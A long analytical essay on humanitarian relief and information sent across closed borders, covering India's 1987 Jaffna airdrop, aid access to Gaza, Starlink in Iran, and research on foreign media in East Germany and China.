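In the spring of 1987 Sri Lanka's army launched an offensive against Tamil guerrillas on the Jaffna peninsula. India, whose southern state of Tamil Nadu had about 55 million Tamils, tried to send food and medicine in fishing boats under a Red Cross flag. Sri Lanka would not let them into its waters. On 4 June five Indian transport aircraft dropped supplies over Jaffna, and four Mirage fighters escorted them, according to Bharat Rakshak, an Indian military history site. Some accounts say there were five fighters.

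India did not ask Sri Lanka for permission. It summoned Sri Lanka's high commissioner at three o'clock that afternoon to tell him about the flight. Relief flights rarely take along both armed fighters and journalists. On this one, the fighters carried air-to-air missiles in case the Sri Lankan air force resisted, and 35 journalists went along, according to Ilankai Tamil Sangam (2007), a Tamil diaspora association.

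India's flight carried real supplies, but only about 25 tons, or less than 100 grams for each of the several hundred thousand people on the peninsula. The flight was much more significant as a message to Sri Lanka's government. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) cited a New Delhi newspaper's report that India had considered intervening militarily on the Tamils' side and had chosen the relief mission instead.

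Sri Lanka called the flight a "naked violation" of its sovereignty and ended the offensive within about a week. Senadhira, a Sri Lankan commentator, says India's action forced the government to stop. A Sri Lankan commander, Ranatunga, denied that fear of India was the reason, though informed sources in Colombo said India had warned the government to reduce its attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Ranatunga had an obvious motive for the denial, and the timing supports Senadhira's account.

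Talks about distributing further Indian supplies soon turned into negotiations for a treaty, which the two governments signed on 29 July. Indian troops then entered Sri Lanka with its government's agreement and were fighting the Tamil Tigers by October.

India had a better humanitarian case than Russia did later. It had first tried an unarmed delivery, and after the airdrop it agreed on arrangements with Sri Lanka. In extreme cases, a state can plead necessity for a single airdrop, but not for a threat of force. India had announced that the escorts would defend the transports against any attack. Since Sri Lanka was entitled to defend its own airspace, this was a threat of force and would probably have defeated the plea.

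### Five signs of genuine relief

A host government can judge a foreign state's intentions only indirectly, by looking for things that honest relief workers can easily offer but that a state using relief as a pretext would find hard to offer.

Inspection at loading is the most direct of these safeguards because it lets a third party open the boxes before anyone can hide anything, as UN monitors did for trucks entering Syria. Inspectors can use an open manifest to know what to expect, compare what left with what arrived, and spot discrepancies such as an eight-ton load on a six-ton truck.

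A neutral carrier has no stake in the war and hopes to work in the country again, so it would lose a great deal by smuggling. Foreign soldiers and their allies have less to lose, and the use of private contractors in Gaza has raised similar doubts. Distribution by need distinguishes aid from supplies for one side. The International Court of Justice also required it in *Nicaragua v. United States*. A sender who mainly wants to feed people should be willing to hand the goods to someone else, even if that means losing the publicity.

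| Sign | Donbas, August 2014 | Abbottabad, 2011 | Jaffna, June 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at loading | 37 of 227 vehicles, at the border | Vaccine would have passed | None by Sri Lanka or a neutral body |
| Open manifest | Russia says it gave full lists; Ukraine says the cargo was unknown | Goods declared, purpose hidden | General description only |
| Neutral carrier | No | Apparently, but the doctor worked for the CIA | No, an air force with armed escorts |
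| Distribution by need | Unverified | No, the team followed its target | Unverified |
| Handing over control | Agreed to a Red Cross role, then left without it | No | Not for the airdrop; later supplies by agreement |

### Where the signs fail

Inspecting supplies would have been least useful in Abbottabad. A customs officer would have found genuine vaccine, accurate papers and a local doctor. The CIA wanted to take something out of the compound, so a search of the supplies could not have exposed the operation. Only someone who knew the medical schedule and was following the campaign from district to district could have recognized the missing second dose as a clue. For health work, surveys and registration of aid recipients, a government would do better to ask what information or samples the staff collect and who receives them.

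The signs also don't reveal when a convoy is a decoy. If ICRC staff had opened every white truck in the Russian convoy of August 2014 and found only buckwheat, the armoured vehicles would still have crossed elsewhere, so Ukraine had to watch the rest of its border as well as the convoy.

Some genuine relief would fail the test. The church planes that flew into Biafra at night shared an airstrip with arms flights and avoided Nigerian inspection, yet they probably saved a great many children. French doctors who walked into Afghanistan without visas could not show the government a manifest without risking an air raid. Failing the test therefore gives a government grounds for suspicion but does not prove a pretext. The test also does little to distinguish India's delivery to Jaffna from Russia's to the Donbas. Both countries used their own forces to carry the aid, and neither completed an independent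 inspection. The two cases differ mostly in how each country behaved before and after the crossing.

Handing control of aid to the host government can make matters worse. Assad's officials took medicines off convoys, so an agency that refused to give them its trucks was not hiding anything. The test for pretext should be whether the sender will hand the goods to a neutral body that both sides can accept.

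A host government can also send no inspectors and then complain that the cargo was not inspected, which is roughly what Russia accused Ukraine of doing. Without an inspection, an honest convoy looks like a dishonest one. Russia's accusation would have been stronger if it had kept the trucks at the border, invited the ICRC to search all of them and published the results. A sender that offers such a search has done what it can, and a government that refuses will find it harder to argue that it feared the convoy carried weapons.

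## Sea and air routes into Gaza

Israel controls what enters Gaza by land, sea and air, but it is not Gaza's host government. Hamas, the armed group that led the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, had governed the territory since 2007, and the Palestinian Authority claims to represent Gaza abroad. Both want outside relief. Unlike in Syria and Sudan, where a sovereign government refused aid, outsiders first have to ask what entitles Israel to refuse it before they decide whether to act without Israel's consent.

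### Occupation and blockade

If Israel occupies Gaza, Article 59 of the Fourth Geneva Convention obliges it to admit relief that people there need. If it is only fighting an enemy that holds Gaza, it can claim wider discretion under Article 23. Israel says the occupation ended when it withdrew its troops and settlers in 2005. Its Supreme Court accepted this in March 2025 when it rejected a petition by Israeli human rights groups for more aid.

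The International Court of Justice disagreed in its *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025), finding that Israel still controlled Gaza's borders, the movement of people and goods, and import taxes after 2005, and so kept an occupier's duties in proportion to that control. Both its control and its duties grew after October 2023. A critic could object that occupation normally means a foreign army has replaced the local authorities, and that a sliding scale makes it hard to tell which duties apply in a given month. This objection has weakened, since Israeli troops still held about half of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

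The judges also repeated that Israel has no sovereignty over any part of the occupied Palestinian territory. A boat that reaches Gaza without Israel's permission therefore does not infringe Israeli sovereignty, whereas a UN convoy that enters Idlib without Syria's consent could infringe Syria's. Israel relies on the law of blockade to stop boats bound for Gaza.

A state at war can blockade an enemy coast, closing it to all ships, including neutral ships on the high seas that are trying to get through. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, forbids a blockade if its sole purpose is to starve civilians or if it harms them excessively compared with its military advantage. If civilians lack food, the blockading state must let food through, but it may search the cargo and prescribe the route. Israel can therefore have a right to stop a particular boat and still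 be breaking its duty to get food to the people of Gaza.

### The advisory opinion and Israel's reply

The judges called the Article 59 duty to agree to relief "unconditional" and found that people in Gaza had been inadequately supplied. Israel may inspect consignments, but not in a way that defeats the duty. It has to base each restriction on a specific rule rather than a general security exception, and it may never use security to justify suspending all humanitarian work.

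Much of the opinion concerns UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws to end the agency's operations, and they took effect the following January. Israel argued that Article 59 covers only impartial organisations and that UNRWA is not one. UN investigators had looked into staff whom Israel accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack, and the agency had dismissed nine. The judges held that this did not show that UNRWA as a whole lacked neutrality, and they found no evidence that it had discriminated in distributing aid. An occupier may normally choose which organisations bring relief, but the judges thought nobody could replace UNRWA at short notice.

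In *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to one that Israel must agree to relief schemes, including UNRWA's. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde dissented, but she joined the unanimous findings that Israel must ensure that people have essential supplies and must not use starvation as a method of warfare. The judges did not rule on whether Israel had broken these duties, because the General Assembly had not asked them to.

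Advisory opinions do not bind states, and Israel rejected this one at once. Its foreign ministry said in *Israel Categorically Rejects the ICJ's "Advisory Opinion"* (2025) that UNRWA still employed more than 1,400 Hamas operatives. That would be roughly one in nine of UNRWA's approximately 13,000 staff in Gaza. Israel's UN ambassador called the opinion shameful (Konstantinou, *Israel Dismisses ICJ's Advisory Opinion Calling It Predictable And Shameful*, 2025). UNRWA's head welcomed it and said the agency had "huge amounts" of supplies waiting in Egypt and Jordan (The National, 2025).

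The inspector general of USAID, the American government's aid agency, also had suspicions about UNRWA and, after an investigation, referred the matter in April 2025 to the State Department official who can bar organisations from American funding (USAID OIG, 2025). The referral is not a finding of wrongdoing. Even if Israel kept UNRWA out because of its objections, Article 59 would still require it to admit enough relief through other impartial bodies.

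### Restrictions since October 2023

Israel announced a total blockade of Gaza within days of the attack, and aid began to enter from Egypt two weeks later. Israeli inspectors searched the trucks and refused goods that they considered dual-use, meaning useful to fighters as well as civilians. Two American senators who visited the Egyptian side of the border in January 2024 saw a warehouse of rejected goods that included oxygen cylinders and generators. They said a whole truck could be turned back over one refused item. In May 2024 the Rafah crossing from Egypt closed after Israel began an offensive there.

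A ceasefire in January 2025 brought 42 days of increased aid. On 2 March Israel stopped all aid, saying that Hamas was stealing supplies to finance its operations, and nothing entered for eleven weeks. The judges later said that security can never justify a general suspension of this kind.

Limited UN deliveries resumed on 19 May. On 27 May Israel launched a separate system through the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), a private American-backed organisation. The UN had handed out food at hundreds of sites, but GHF had only a few, mostly in the south and guarded by American security contractors. People had to walk past Israeli troops to reach these sites. The UN and established aid organisations refused to take part because they thought the system endangered people and breached humanitarian principles.

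The International Court of Justice cites an OCHA count of more than 2,100 Palestinians killed at or near GHF's sites. Israel's army said its soldiers had fired warning shots at people who came too close, and it disputed the tolls. When it closed in November 2025, GHF said it had delivered 187 million meals. That is about two-thirds of a meal a day for each of Gaza's 2.1 million people over the four and a half months before the ceasefire. In August 2025 the international body that classifies hunger confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City, far from most of GHF's sites.

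Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israel agreed to let in about 4,200 trucks a week. The Security Council endorsed the wider American peace plan that November in resolution 2803.

### Israel's reasons

The strongest part of Israel's argument about diversion is that much of the aid did not reach the people it was meant for. By the UN's own count, crowds or armed men took the cargo of nearly nine in ten UN trucks between 19 May and early August 2025.

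Evidence that Hamas was organising the theft is much weaker. An internal USAID analysis, which Reuters reported in July 2025, examined 156 losses of American-funded supplies and found no evidence of systematic theft by Hamas. The State Department disputed this, and the analysts acknowledged they could not vet everyone who received aid. In the same week, *The New York Times* quoted Israeli military officials who said the army had no proof that Hamas had systematically stolen from the UN. Neither report rules out smaller thefts or theft from organisations with weaker controls.

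Hunger probably explains much of the looting, since people have little reason to rob a truck for flour unless flour is scarce. If so, closing the crossings made diversion worse. Israel also says that Hamas taxes goods and controls their sale. This is plausible, but it applies more to traders' goods than to free food, and Israel has let in large amounts of traders' goods.

Security concerns justify searches and some refusals, because Hamas could use certain pipes, fuels and chemicals to make weapons. But the case for refusing tents and hospital oxygen is weaker, and security concerns cannot explain why no food entered for eleven weeks.

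### The American pier

In March 2024 President Biden ordered the US military to build a floating pier on Gaza's coast. The pier had Israel's permission and help. Israeli officials cleared the cargo in Cyprus, Israeli army engineers anchored the pier to the beach so that no American soldier had to land, and Israeli troops guarded the shore, according to USAID OIG's *USAID's Gaza Response* (2024). The airdrops also had Israel's permission. Among the sea and air routes, only the activists' flotillas tried to reach Gaza without it.

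USAID staff worried that the pier would distract from efforts to open the land crossings, which they considered more efficient. WFP, which was to distribute the food, wanted the pier in the north, where hunger was worst, and wanted troops from a neutral country to guard the aid. The US Defense Department instead chose a site on the central coast, where it thought it could better protect its own people, and no third country offered troops.

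The pier could not work in more than moderate waves. It operated for 20 of 63 days, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Management Advisory* (DoD OIG, 2024). On shore, crowds took the aid from 12 of the first 26 trucks. On 8 June Israeli forces rescued four hostages nearby in a raid that killed many Palestinians. Video of the soldiers with the pier behind them led people to believe that Israel had used the pier for the attack. The US military denied this, but the UN stopped work at the pier for almost three weeks. Meanwhile the Americans kept unloading, and 8,860 pallets piled up on the beach, about four-fifths of everything the pier delivered.

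The pier brought in 8,100 tonnes of aid for an estimated $230 million. At 20 tonnes a truck, that is about 405 truckloads, less than a day's traffic at the rate Israel accepted in the 2025 ceasefire. Each truckload cost about $570,000 to deliver. USAID OIG (2025) valued 171 tonnes of high-energy biscuits sent by this route at $273,600, or $32,000 a truckload, so delivery cost almost 18 times as much as the biscuits. If the pier had run for the planned 90 days at the same daily rate and the same total cost, delivery would still have cost about four times as much as the biscuits.

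One American soldier, Quandarius Stanley, died of injuries he suffered on the mission, according to Military Times (2025). The military counted 62 injuries among its personnel, but investigators could not tell how many had happened on duty, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Repairs to boats and equipment cost about $31 million. DoD OIG (2025) found that the Army and Navy had let their units for this kind of work fall below their own readiness standards.

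One argument for the pier is that it brought in aid while deliveries by road were falling. WFP received 7,086 tonnes through the southern crossings in June but only 1,148 in the first 18 days of July, when the pier supplied more than half of its aid. Much of the pier's July aid was probably backlog from the beach, but people still needed it. USAID estimated that the pier delivered enough food in total for 450,000 people for one month, short of its goal of feeding 500,000 people a month for three months.

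### Airdrops and the Cyprus corridor

Jordan began dropping supplies into Gaza in November 2023, and the United States, Britain and others joined it the following spring. Britain's air force dropped about 110 tonnes in 11 flights, an average of about 10 tonnes, or half a truckload, per flight. When drops resumed in July 2025, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates delivered 25 tonnes on the first day. UNRWA's head said that airdrops cost at least 100 times as much as delivery by truck.

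Some airdrops killed people, as they had in northern Iraq in 1991. In March 2024 a parachute failed to open and the falling pallets killed five people. A few weeks later twelve people drowned trying to reach packages in the sea. By August 2025 Gaza's Hamas-run media office had counted 23 deaths from airdrops. No one on the ground could make sure the food went to those who needed it most, so the strongest and fastest often got it.

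The sea route from Cyprus started in March 2024, two months before the pier opened. The charity World Central Kitchen made the first delivery, which was 200 tonnes of food, or ten truckloads. On 1 April its staff unloaded another 100 tonnes, and Israeli drones then killed seven of them on the road. The charity had agreed their route with the Israeli army, which called the attack a grave mistake. Ships with the rest of the cargo turned back.

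The corridor has since become a substantial supply line, but its goods pass through Ashdod, an Israeli port about 37 kilometres north of Gaza. The Palestine News Network (2026), summarising Israeli data in the newspaper *Haaretz*, reported that some 7,000 trucks of goods from Cyprus entered Gaza by this route between March and mid-November 2026. That is about 17 times the pier's total.

| Route | Days in use | Tonnes | Truckloads | Cost | Deaths |
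|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road from Egypt and Jordan, WFP aid only, May to 18 July 2024 | Up to 79 | 20,780 | 1,039 | Cheapest per tonne | Over 100 at one convoy in Gaza City, February 2024 |
| American pier, May to July 2024 | 20 | 8,100 | 405 | $230 million | 1 soldier |
| British airdrops, spring 2024 | 11 flights | 110 | 5 or 6 | 100 times road or more (UNRWA's estimate for all airdrops) | 23 from all countries' drops |
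| Cyprus via Ashdod, March to mid-November 2026 | About 8 months | Roughly 140,000 | 7,000 | – | 7 aid workers on the earlier Cyprus route |

The death figures do not show which route was safest per tonne, because they cover different periods and the roads carried far more aid. In the February 2024 case, Palestinian officials blamed Israeli gunfire, while Israel said most of the victims had died in a crush. The comparison is clear on volume and cost. Ships were useful when they unloaded at a working port, which was in Israel. The governments that paid for the pier and the airdrops had Israel's consent to deliver aid but lacked its cooperation at the land crossings.

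### The flotillas

Activists have tried to reach Gaza by boat since Israel declared its naval blockade in January 2009. In 2010 Israeli commandos killed nine people when they seized the Turkish ship *Mavi Marmara*, and a tenth died later. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found the blockade unlawful because of its effect on civilians. A later UN panel led by Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, judged the blockade lawful but the force used in the raid excessive.

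The campaign revived in 2025. In May, drones hit the ship *Conscience* off Malta before it could set out for Gaza, and its organisers blamed Israel. On 9 June Israeli forces boarded the *Madleen*, a yacht with twelve people on board, about 185 kilometres from Gaza. It carried baby formula, rice and medical supplies, which Israel said came to less than a truckload. Israel stopped a second boat, the *Handala*, in July.

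More than 40 boats carrying over 450 people sailed in the Global Sumud Flotilla that autumn. Israel's navy stopped most of them on 1 and 2 October, about 130 kilometres from Gaza, and the last on 3 October. A week after the first interceptions, it seized nine more boats about 220 kilometres out. Their organisers valued the medicines, breathing equipment and food on board at $110,000. Israel took the passengers to Ashdod and deported them.

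All these interceptions took place in international waters, where a ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. Israel relied on the exception for ships trying to breach a blockade. The organisers replied that the blockade was unlawful because Israel was using it to starve civilians and punish them collectively, so it gave Israel no right to board any ship.

The organisers' argument was strongest during the closure of spring 2025, when Israel was letting no food in by any route and so could not claim to be merely choosing which route food should take. But the naval blockade dates from 2009, and stopping weapons was clearly one of its purposes, so it would be difficult to show that its sole purpose was starvation. A lawyer would do better to argue that the harm to civilians had become excessive.

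In September 2025 Israel offered to let the Sumud boats unload at Ashkelon, in Israel, and promised to send the goods on. Italy proposed leaving them in Cyprus for the Catholic Church to deliver. The organisers turned down both offers, saying that they meant to break the siege as well as deliver aid. They had reason to distrust Israel's promise, but both sides could probably have accepted the Church as a carrier. The organisers showed by refusing the Italian plan that the voyage mattered more to them than the cargo, as India had shown over Jaffna in 1987. Unlike India, they were private and unarmed, and they were open about their political aim. Their publicity may have helped Gaza more than their food did, but no one has measured its effect.

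### Access in late 2026

Israel and its critics disagree about whether it has kept to the ceasefire terms. Gaza Herald's *Israeli Data Reveals Gaza Aid Deliveries Fall Far Short of Ceasefire Commitments* (2026), which also draws on *Haaretz*, cites figures from COGAT, the Israeli defence body that manages the crossings. They show about 4,700 trucks entering Gaza in March 2026, just over 13,000 in September and just over 6,500 in October. The agreed level was about 18,200 a month, so even September's total was less than three-quarters of it. COGAT called the report inaccurate and said Israel was doing more than the agreement required.

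In August the Israeli military said that about 600 trucks were entering each day, according to Israel National News' *IDF* (2026). That would be 18,600 for the month, but COGAT had reported about 10,000 for August to an American-led coordination centre. COGAT has stopped publishing full monthly totals, so outsiders cannot easily find out why the numbers differ.

Israel has a stronger case on food than on truck numbers. COGAT reported that 1.78 million tons of food entered Gaza between the ceasefire and early June, three times what WFP considered necessary (Eichner, 2026, *Israel provided Gaza with triple the food it needed during ceasefire*). If this figure is right, it comes to about 3.5 kilograms per person a day. It includes food that people had to buy, though COGAT says the free food alone exceeded the need. About two-thirds of the trucks since March have carried goods bought in Israel,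 and families without an income may not be able to afford what is in the shops.

Fuel and shelter are now in shortest supply. OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026), published in early December, warned that at least 26 health facilities could run out of fuel within a week. Almost 295,000 households needed help with shelter for the winter. The UN and its partners unloaded 1,419 trucks in November, 35 percent fewer than in October.

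Both Israeli restrictions and a lack of money limit the aid entering Gaza. Israel's military said in November that aid organisations had not yet acted on about half of the requests it had approved, partly for lack of money (Swan, 2026, *8,200 trucks of winter supplies allowed into Gaza, IDF says*). OCHA partly supports this, reporting that funding cuts have left agencies with less cargo to send and that the shelter programme would be $144 million short even if every expected shipment got in. But a lack of money does not explain Israel's refusals. Israel has turned down applications from 36 relief organisations, according to the Palestine News Network, and still restricts dual-use goods.

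On 12 November, Britain, Qatar and Jordan led 53 countries and organisations in an appeal to Israel's incoming government (Kossaify, *53 countries at UN urge incoming Israeli government to open up Gaza*, 2026). They asked it to admit aid quickly through all available crossings and land routes, and to allow in more dual-use goods for shelter, fuel, water and health care (WAFA, *53 countries and organizations urge Israel to allow unhindered humanitarian aid*, 2026), but did not ask for another pier. Three weeks later, the UN secretary-general again told Israel to stop blocking aid, as a five-year-old drowned in floods in Gaza (Kossaify, *Stop blocking aid to Gaza, UN chief tells Israel as 5-year-old drowns*, 2026).

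### Private contractors

GHF has closed, but other private operators are still seeking this kind of work. The best known is Fogbow, a small American company that has delivered aid in Gaza and South Sudan. The New Humanitarian's *Rethinking Humanitarianism* (2026) reports that Fogbow's chief executive, Brook Jerue, says the company follows the same principles as everyone else and attracts criticism because it is an outsider.

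Beatrice Lindstrom, a human rights lawyer at Harvard, distinguishes Fogbow from GHF, whose work she links to the killing of people seeking aid. But she sees similarities in their corporate incentives and their closeness to warring states. She argues that such companies ask the public to judge them as businesses rather than as relief organisations. People who depend on the aid may then be unable to find out who decides where it goes. Lindstrom concedes that traditional charities are also not very accountable to the people they serve.

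Companies can be useful for moving cargo, and UN agencies routinely hire hauliers and shipping lines. The risk is greater when a company also chooses who gets the food and where, especially if its client is a party to the war. GHF's few sites suited Israel's wish to keep supplies from Hamas, but they did not match where hungry people were. A donor considering a company like Fogbow should ask who picks the destinations and whether the company could refuse one its client chose for military reasons.

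## Sending information into closed states

Information is the least intrusive thing that outsiders can send across a closed border. A radio programme needs no road, visa or warehouse, and it cannot be used to smuggle weapons. It can also save lives. Myanmar's military government issued no general alert before Cyclone Nargis, but a foreign station needs no government permission to warn any villager who has a radio. A government's right to refuse a food convoy may therefore not extend to a broadcast.

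### The right to listen and the licence to transmit

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds Iran and North Korea among others, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, public health or morals. The test resembles the one for refusing relief, but a relief convoy needs the government's consent, whereas a listener may receive information unless the government can justify stopping her.

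However, listeners hold this right mainly against their own governments. The Covenant obliges each state to respect the rights of people within its territory and jurisdiction, so it does not clearly entitle a foreign state to broadcast to them.

The Radio Regulations, a treaty under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), forbid private operators to run a transmitter without a licence from the government responsible for it. A satellite internet terminal transmits as well as receives, so it needs a licence from the country where it stands. The rule does not cover a listener's shortwave radio, which only receives. The Regulations also limit most broadcasters to the power they need to cover their own country, but this limit does not apply to the main shortwave bands, on which states have broadcast to one another since the 1920s.

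Many governments wanted a stricter rule for satellite television. In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution recommending that states reach agreements with the receiving country before broadcasting to it by satellite. The vote was 107 to 13, with 13 abstentions, and much of the West opposed the resolution.

### Starlink in Iran

Iran's government has cut its 90 million people off from the global internet twice in 2026, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’* (2026). The first lasted three weeks during protests in January, and the second lasted 88 days at the start of the war with the United States and Israel. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, offers a way around such shutdowns, but Iran has not licensed it.

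Iran has complained about Starlink since 2023 to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which applies the radio rules. Its complaint is mainly against Norway, which registered Starlink's frequencies with the ITU, and the United States. The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* records the exchange. Norway reported that Starlink could not practicably check whether each terminal was in a country that had not authorized the service. The Board did not accept this, because Starlink had located and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. Ugandan authorities got illegal terminals switched off within 24 hours, according to de Selding (2026).

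Norway then declined to make the company act unless the rules explicitly required it, and the United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was breaking the rules and urged both governments to have the terminals in Iran disabled, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies. Iran asked for a suspension again that summer and got the same answer, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). The Board will report the problem to the world radio conference in 2027, where states can change the rules. In October Iran summoned Norway's ambassador to protest, according to *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

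Iran has the better case on the licence. Norway's objection to the duty to disable terminals remotely is stronger than its objection on the licence, because the Board describes that duty as implied.

The licence rule is harsher than the law on relief because it does not ban arbitrary refusal. A government that has cut off its whole population can invoke the rule as easily as one that only wants order on its airwaves. Uganda's request came shortly before a general election. An 88-day shutdown of an entire country would be very hard to justify as necessary under Article 19, even in wartime. But an unjustified shutdown would be a wrong by Iran against Iranians. It would not give SpaceX a licence, just as an arbitrary refusal of relief does not give a foreign convoy permission to enter.

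Iran also has some reason to suspect that outside efforts to provide internet access are a pretext for toppling its government. Naftali Bennett, Israel's prime minister in 2021 and 2022, said he had started a process to smuggle tens of thousands of Starlink terminals into Iran (Cornwell and Scheer, 2026, *Israel smuggled Starlink systems into Iran, former PM says*). He said the terminals were meant to help protesters coordinate and ultimately topple the government. He also said that his successors stopped the effort and that the terminals were not there when the protests came.

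Starlink terminals can serve either side in a war. The National's *Iran ‘used Starlink’ against US forces* (2026) covers a report that Iran used the service against American forces. SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (2026) says that SpaceX denies this.

### How each channel works and how governments block it

Shortwave signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can reach a cheap receiver thousands of kilometres away. Listening leaves no electronic record. Governments jam the signals by transmitting noise on the same frequency. North Korea also fixes the dials of its radios to state stations and punishes people who alter them.

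Jamming can be hard to prove after the fact. Britain reported interference on 15,295 kHz, a frequency the BBC uses. China then monitored the frequency and told the International Telecommunication Union that it had heard only the BBC. Britain has checked daily since 26 March 2026 and found no interference, but those checks can't show whether there was any before then.

Satellite television needs a dish, which police can see from the street and confiscate. A government can also jam reception locally or beam a stronger signal at the satellite, which can disrupt the channel for viewers in other countries too.

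Circumvention software, such as a virtual private network, encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server abroad, so the censor cannot see which site the user is visiting. Censors respond by blocking the servers' addresses or by recognising the pattern of the traffic. The software does not work when a government cuts the connection altogether, and satellite internet matters most during these shutdowns.

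An anonymous telecommunications expert in Tehran told Al Jazeera, in a report that the Dominican Republic Post republished, that Iran counters Starlink with several kinds of jammer and false GPS signals, which slow the setup of new terminals. The authorities can also recognise a Starlink connection when its user opens a domestic app. They use patrols and drones to search for terminals, and they raid shops that sell them.

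Very few North Koreans can reach the global internet, so activists rely on physical objects. They float leaflets, dollar bills and memory sticks of South Korean dramas over the border by balloon, and smugglers bring memory sticks in from China. Balloons land wherever the wind carries them, so the senders rarely know who finds the cargo.

South Korea has repeatedly changed its policy on the balloons. North Korean troops fired at some in 2014, which alarmed residents on the southern side. In June 2020 North Korea blew up the two countries' liaison office during a dispute over leaflets. South Korea's parliament banned the launches that December, with penalties of up to three years in prison. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban in September 2023 as an excessive limit on free speech, and noted that police could deal with dangerous launches individually. In December 2025 parliament passed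 narrower restrictions through aviation and policing law.

The 2023 ruling seems the most sensible of these positions. Villagers near the launch sites did not choose to risk return fire, so the state may protect them, but protecting them does not require banning launches that endanger nobody.

Broadcasts also stop when their funders withdraw. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency that oversees America's foreign broadcasters cut to the minimum the law requires. Voice of America put nearly all its staff on leave, and the agency tried to end the grants of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. Court rulings reversed some of this, but Radio Free Asia suspended its news operations at the end of October. That summer, South Korea's intelligence service had ended its radio broadcasts to the North, which had continued through decades of jamming.

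### West German television in East Germany

People who send information into closed states often expect it to weaken the government. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) tested this in communist East Germany, where most people could watch West German television. It used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell.

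Kern and Hainmueller used geographic differences in reception. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who disliked the government may have been more eager to watch. Hills and distance cut most of the Dresden district off from the signal, and 64 percent of respondents there never watched, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. Dresden resembled the other districts in income, housing and pre-television voting. East Germans rarely moved house, so few people could have left Dresden for better reception.

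The method divides the difference in political support between areas with and without the signal by the difference in the share of people who watch. For example, support might average 0.12 points higher where the signal reaches, and the share who watch might be 60 percentage points higher. If television caused the whole difference in support, it raised support by 0.12 divided by 0.6, or 0.2 points, among people who watched because the signal reached them.

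Viewers felt closer to East Germany and agreed more with its ideology and its use of power, by an estimated 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale after adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations. Kern and Hainmueller call this an increase of 11 to 15 percent, but against average answers of 2.7 to 3.0 it is nearer 7 to 9 percent.

Entertainment appears to be the main reason. Access to West German television raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller argue that watching Western programmes made life under communism more bearable. They also found weaker evidence that reports of unemployment and crime put viewers off the West.

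The finding holds only if people in Dresden had no other reason to be discontented, and a survey of young people doesn't show what their parents thought. The television was also mostly entertainment, so the result may not apply to a news station. But Kern later compared similar counties with and without the signal and found no evidence that West German television spurred the 1989 protests, according to The Monkey Cage (2011).

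### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing censorship, while a control group had only the ordinary internet. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students who had the tools to visit blocked Western news sites. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, the experiment ran from 2015 to 2017. Reports of the number of students range from 1,400 to 1,800.

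Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. Lack of interest may not have been the reason, since students who had received the encouragement kept reading after it ended. The changes in their views were large and lasting. They knew more about current events, were more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and were more likely to plan to leave China, according to the American Economic Association.

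The students passed on only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could therefore survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. University students in Beijing are not typical of China, and people living through a shutdown may want news far more than they did. Still, the experiment suggests that donors who pay only for access tools should also spend money helping people find something worth reading.

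The results of the two studies weaken the argument that a state may override another's rules because its broadcasts will bring democracy. They don't weaken the case for access as a right, since an East German who watched Western game shows and grew more content was still exercising her freedom to receive information.

### Who takes the risk

Broadcasters in Washington or Seoul are usually safe while their listeners may go to prison, whereas a lorry driver who takes aid across a closed border shares the danger with the people he is helping. In Iran, using or possessing Starlink carries a sentence of six months to two years, and importing or distributing it carries up to five years. People also convicted of espionage can face execution. Under a 2020 law, North Koreans risk up to 15 years of forced labour for watching South Korean media and can face death for distributing it.

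A sender who can foresee that recipients may be punished should choose a channel that limits this risk. A shortwave listener can decide whether to tune in and can change the station when someone knocks. A Starlink user also chooses to connect, but has to hide a dish that transmits. Balloons are the hardest channel to defend in this respect, because a farmer who finds a memory stick in his field did not choose to receive it, and the police may not believe him.

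### Propaganda and reciprocity

Governments that jam foreign stations often call them propaganda, and the stations' history gives that charge some support. The CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe until the early 1970s. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, some of its broadcasts encouraged listeners to expect Western military help, which never came. Broadcasts that raise false hopes can get people killed, even when no one sends weapons across the border.

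Openness reduces this risk, as an open manifest does for a relief convoy. The host government can record a broadcast, check it and answer it. A station can also disclose who funds it, publish corrections and keep officials out of its newsroom. These safeguards do not work for a satellite terminal, because its traffic is private and encrypted. Iran's security objection is therefore stronger against Starlink than against the BBC's Persian service.

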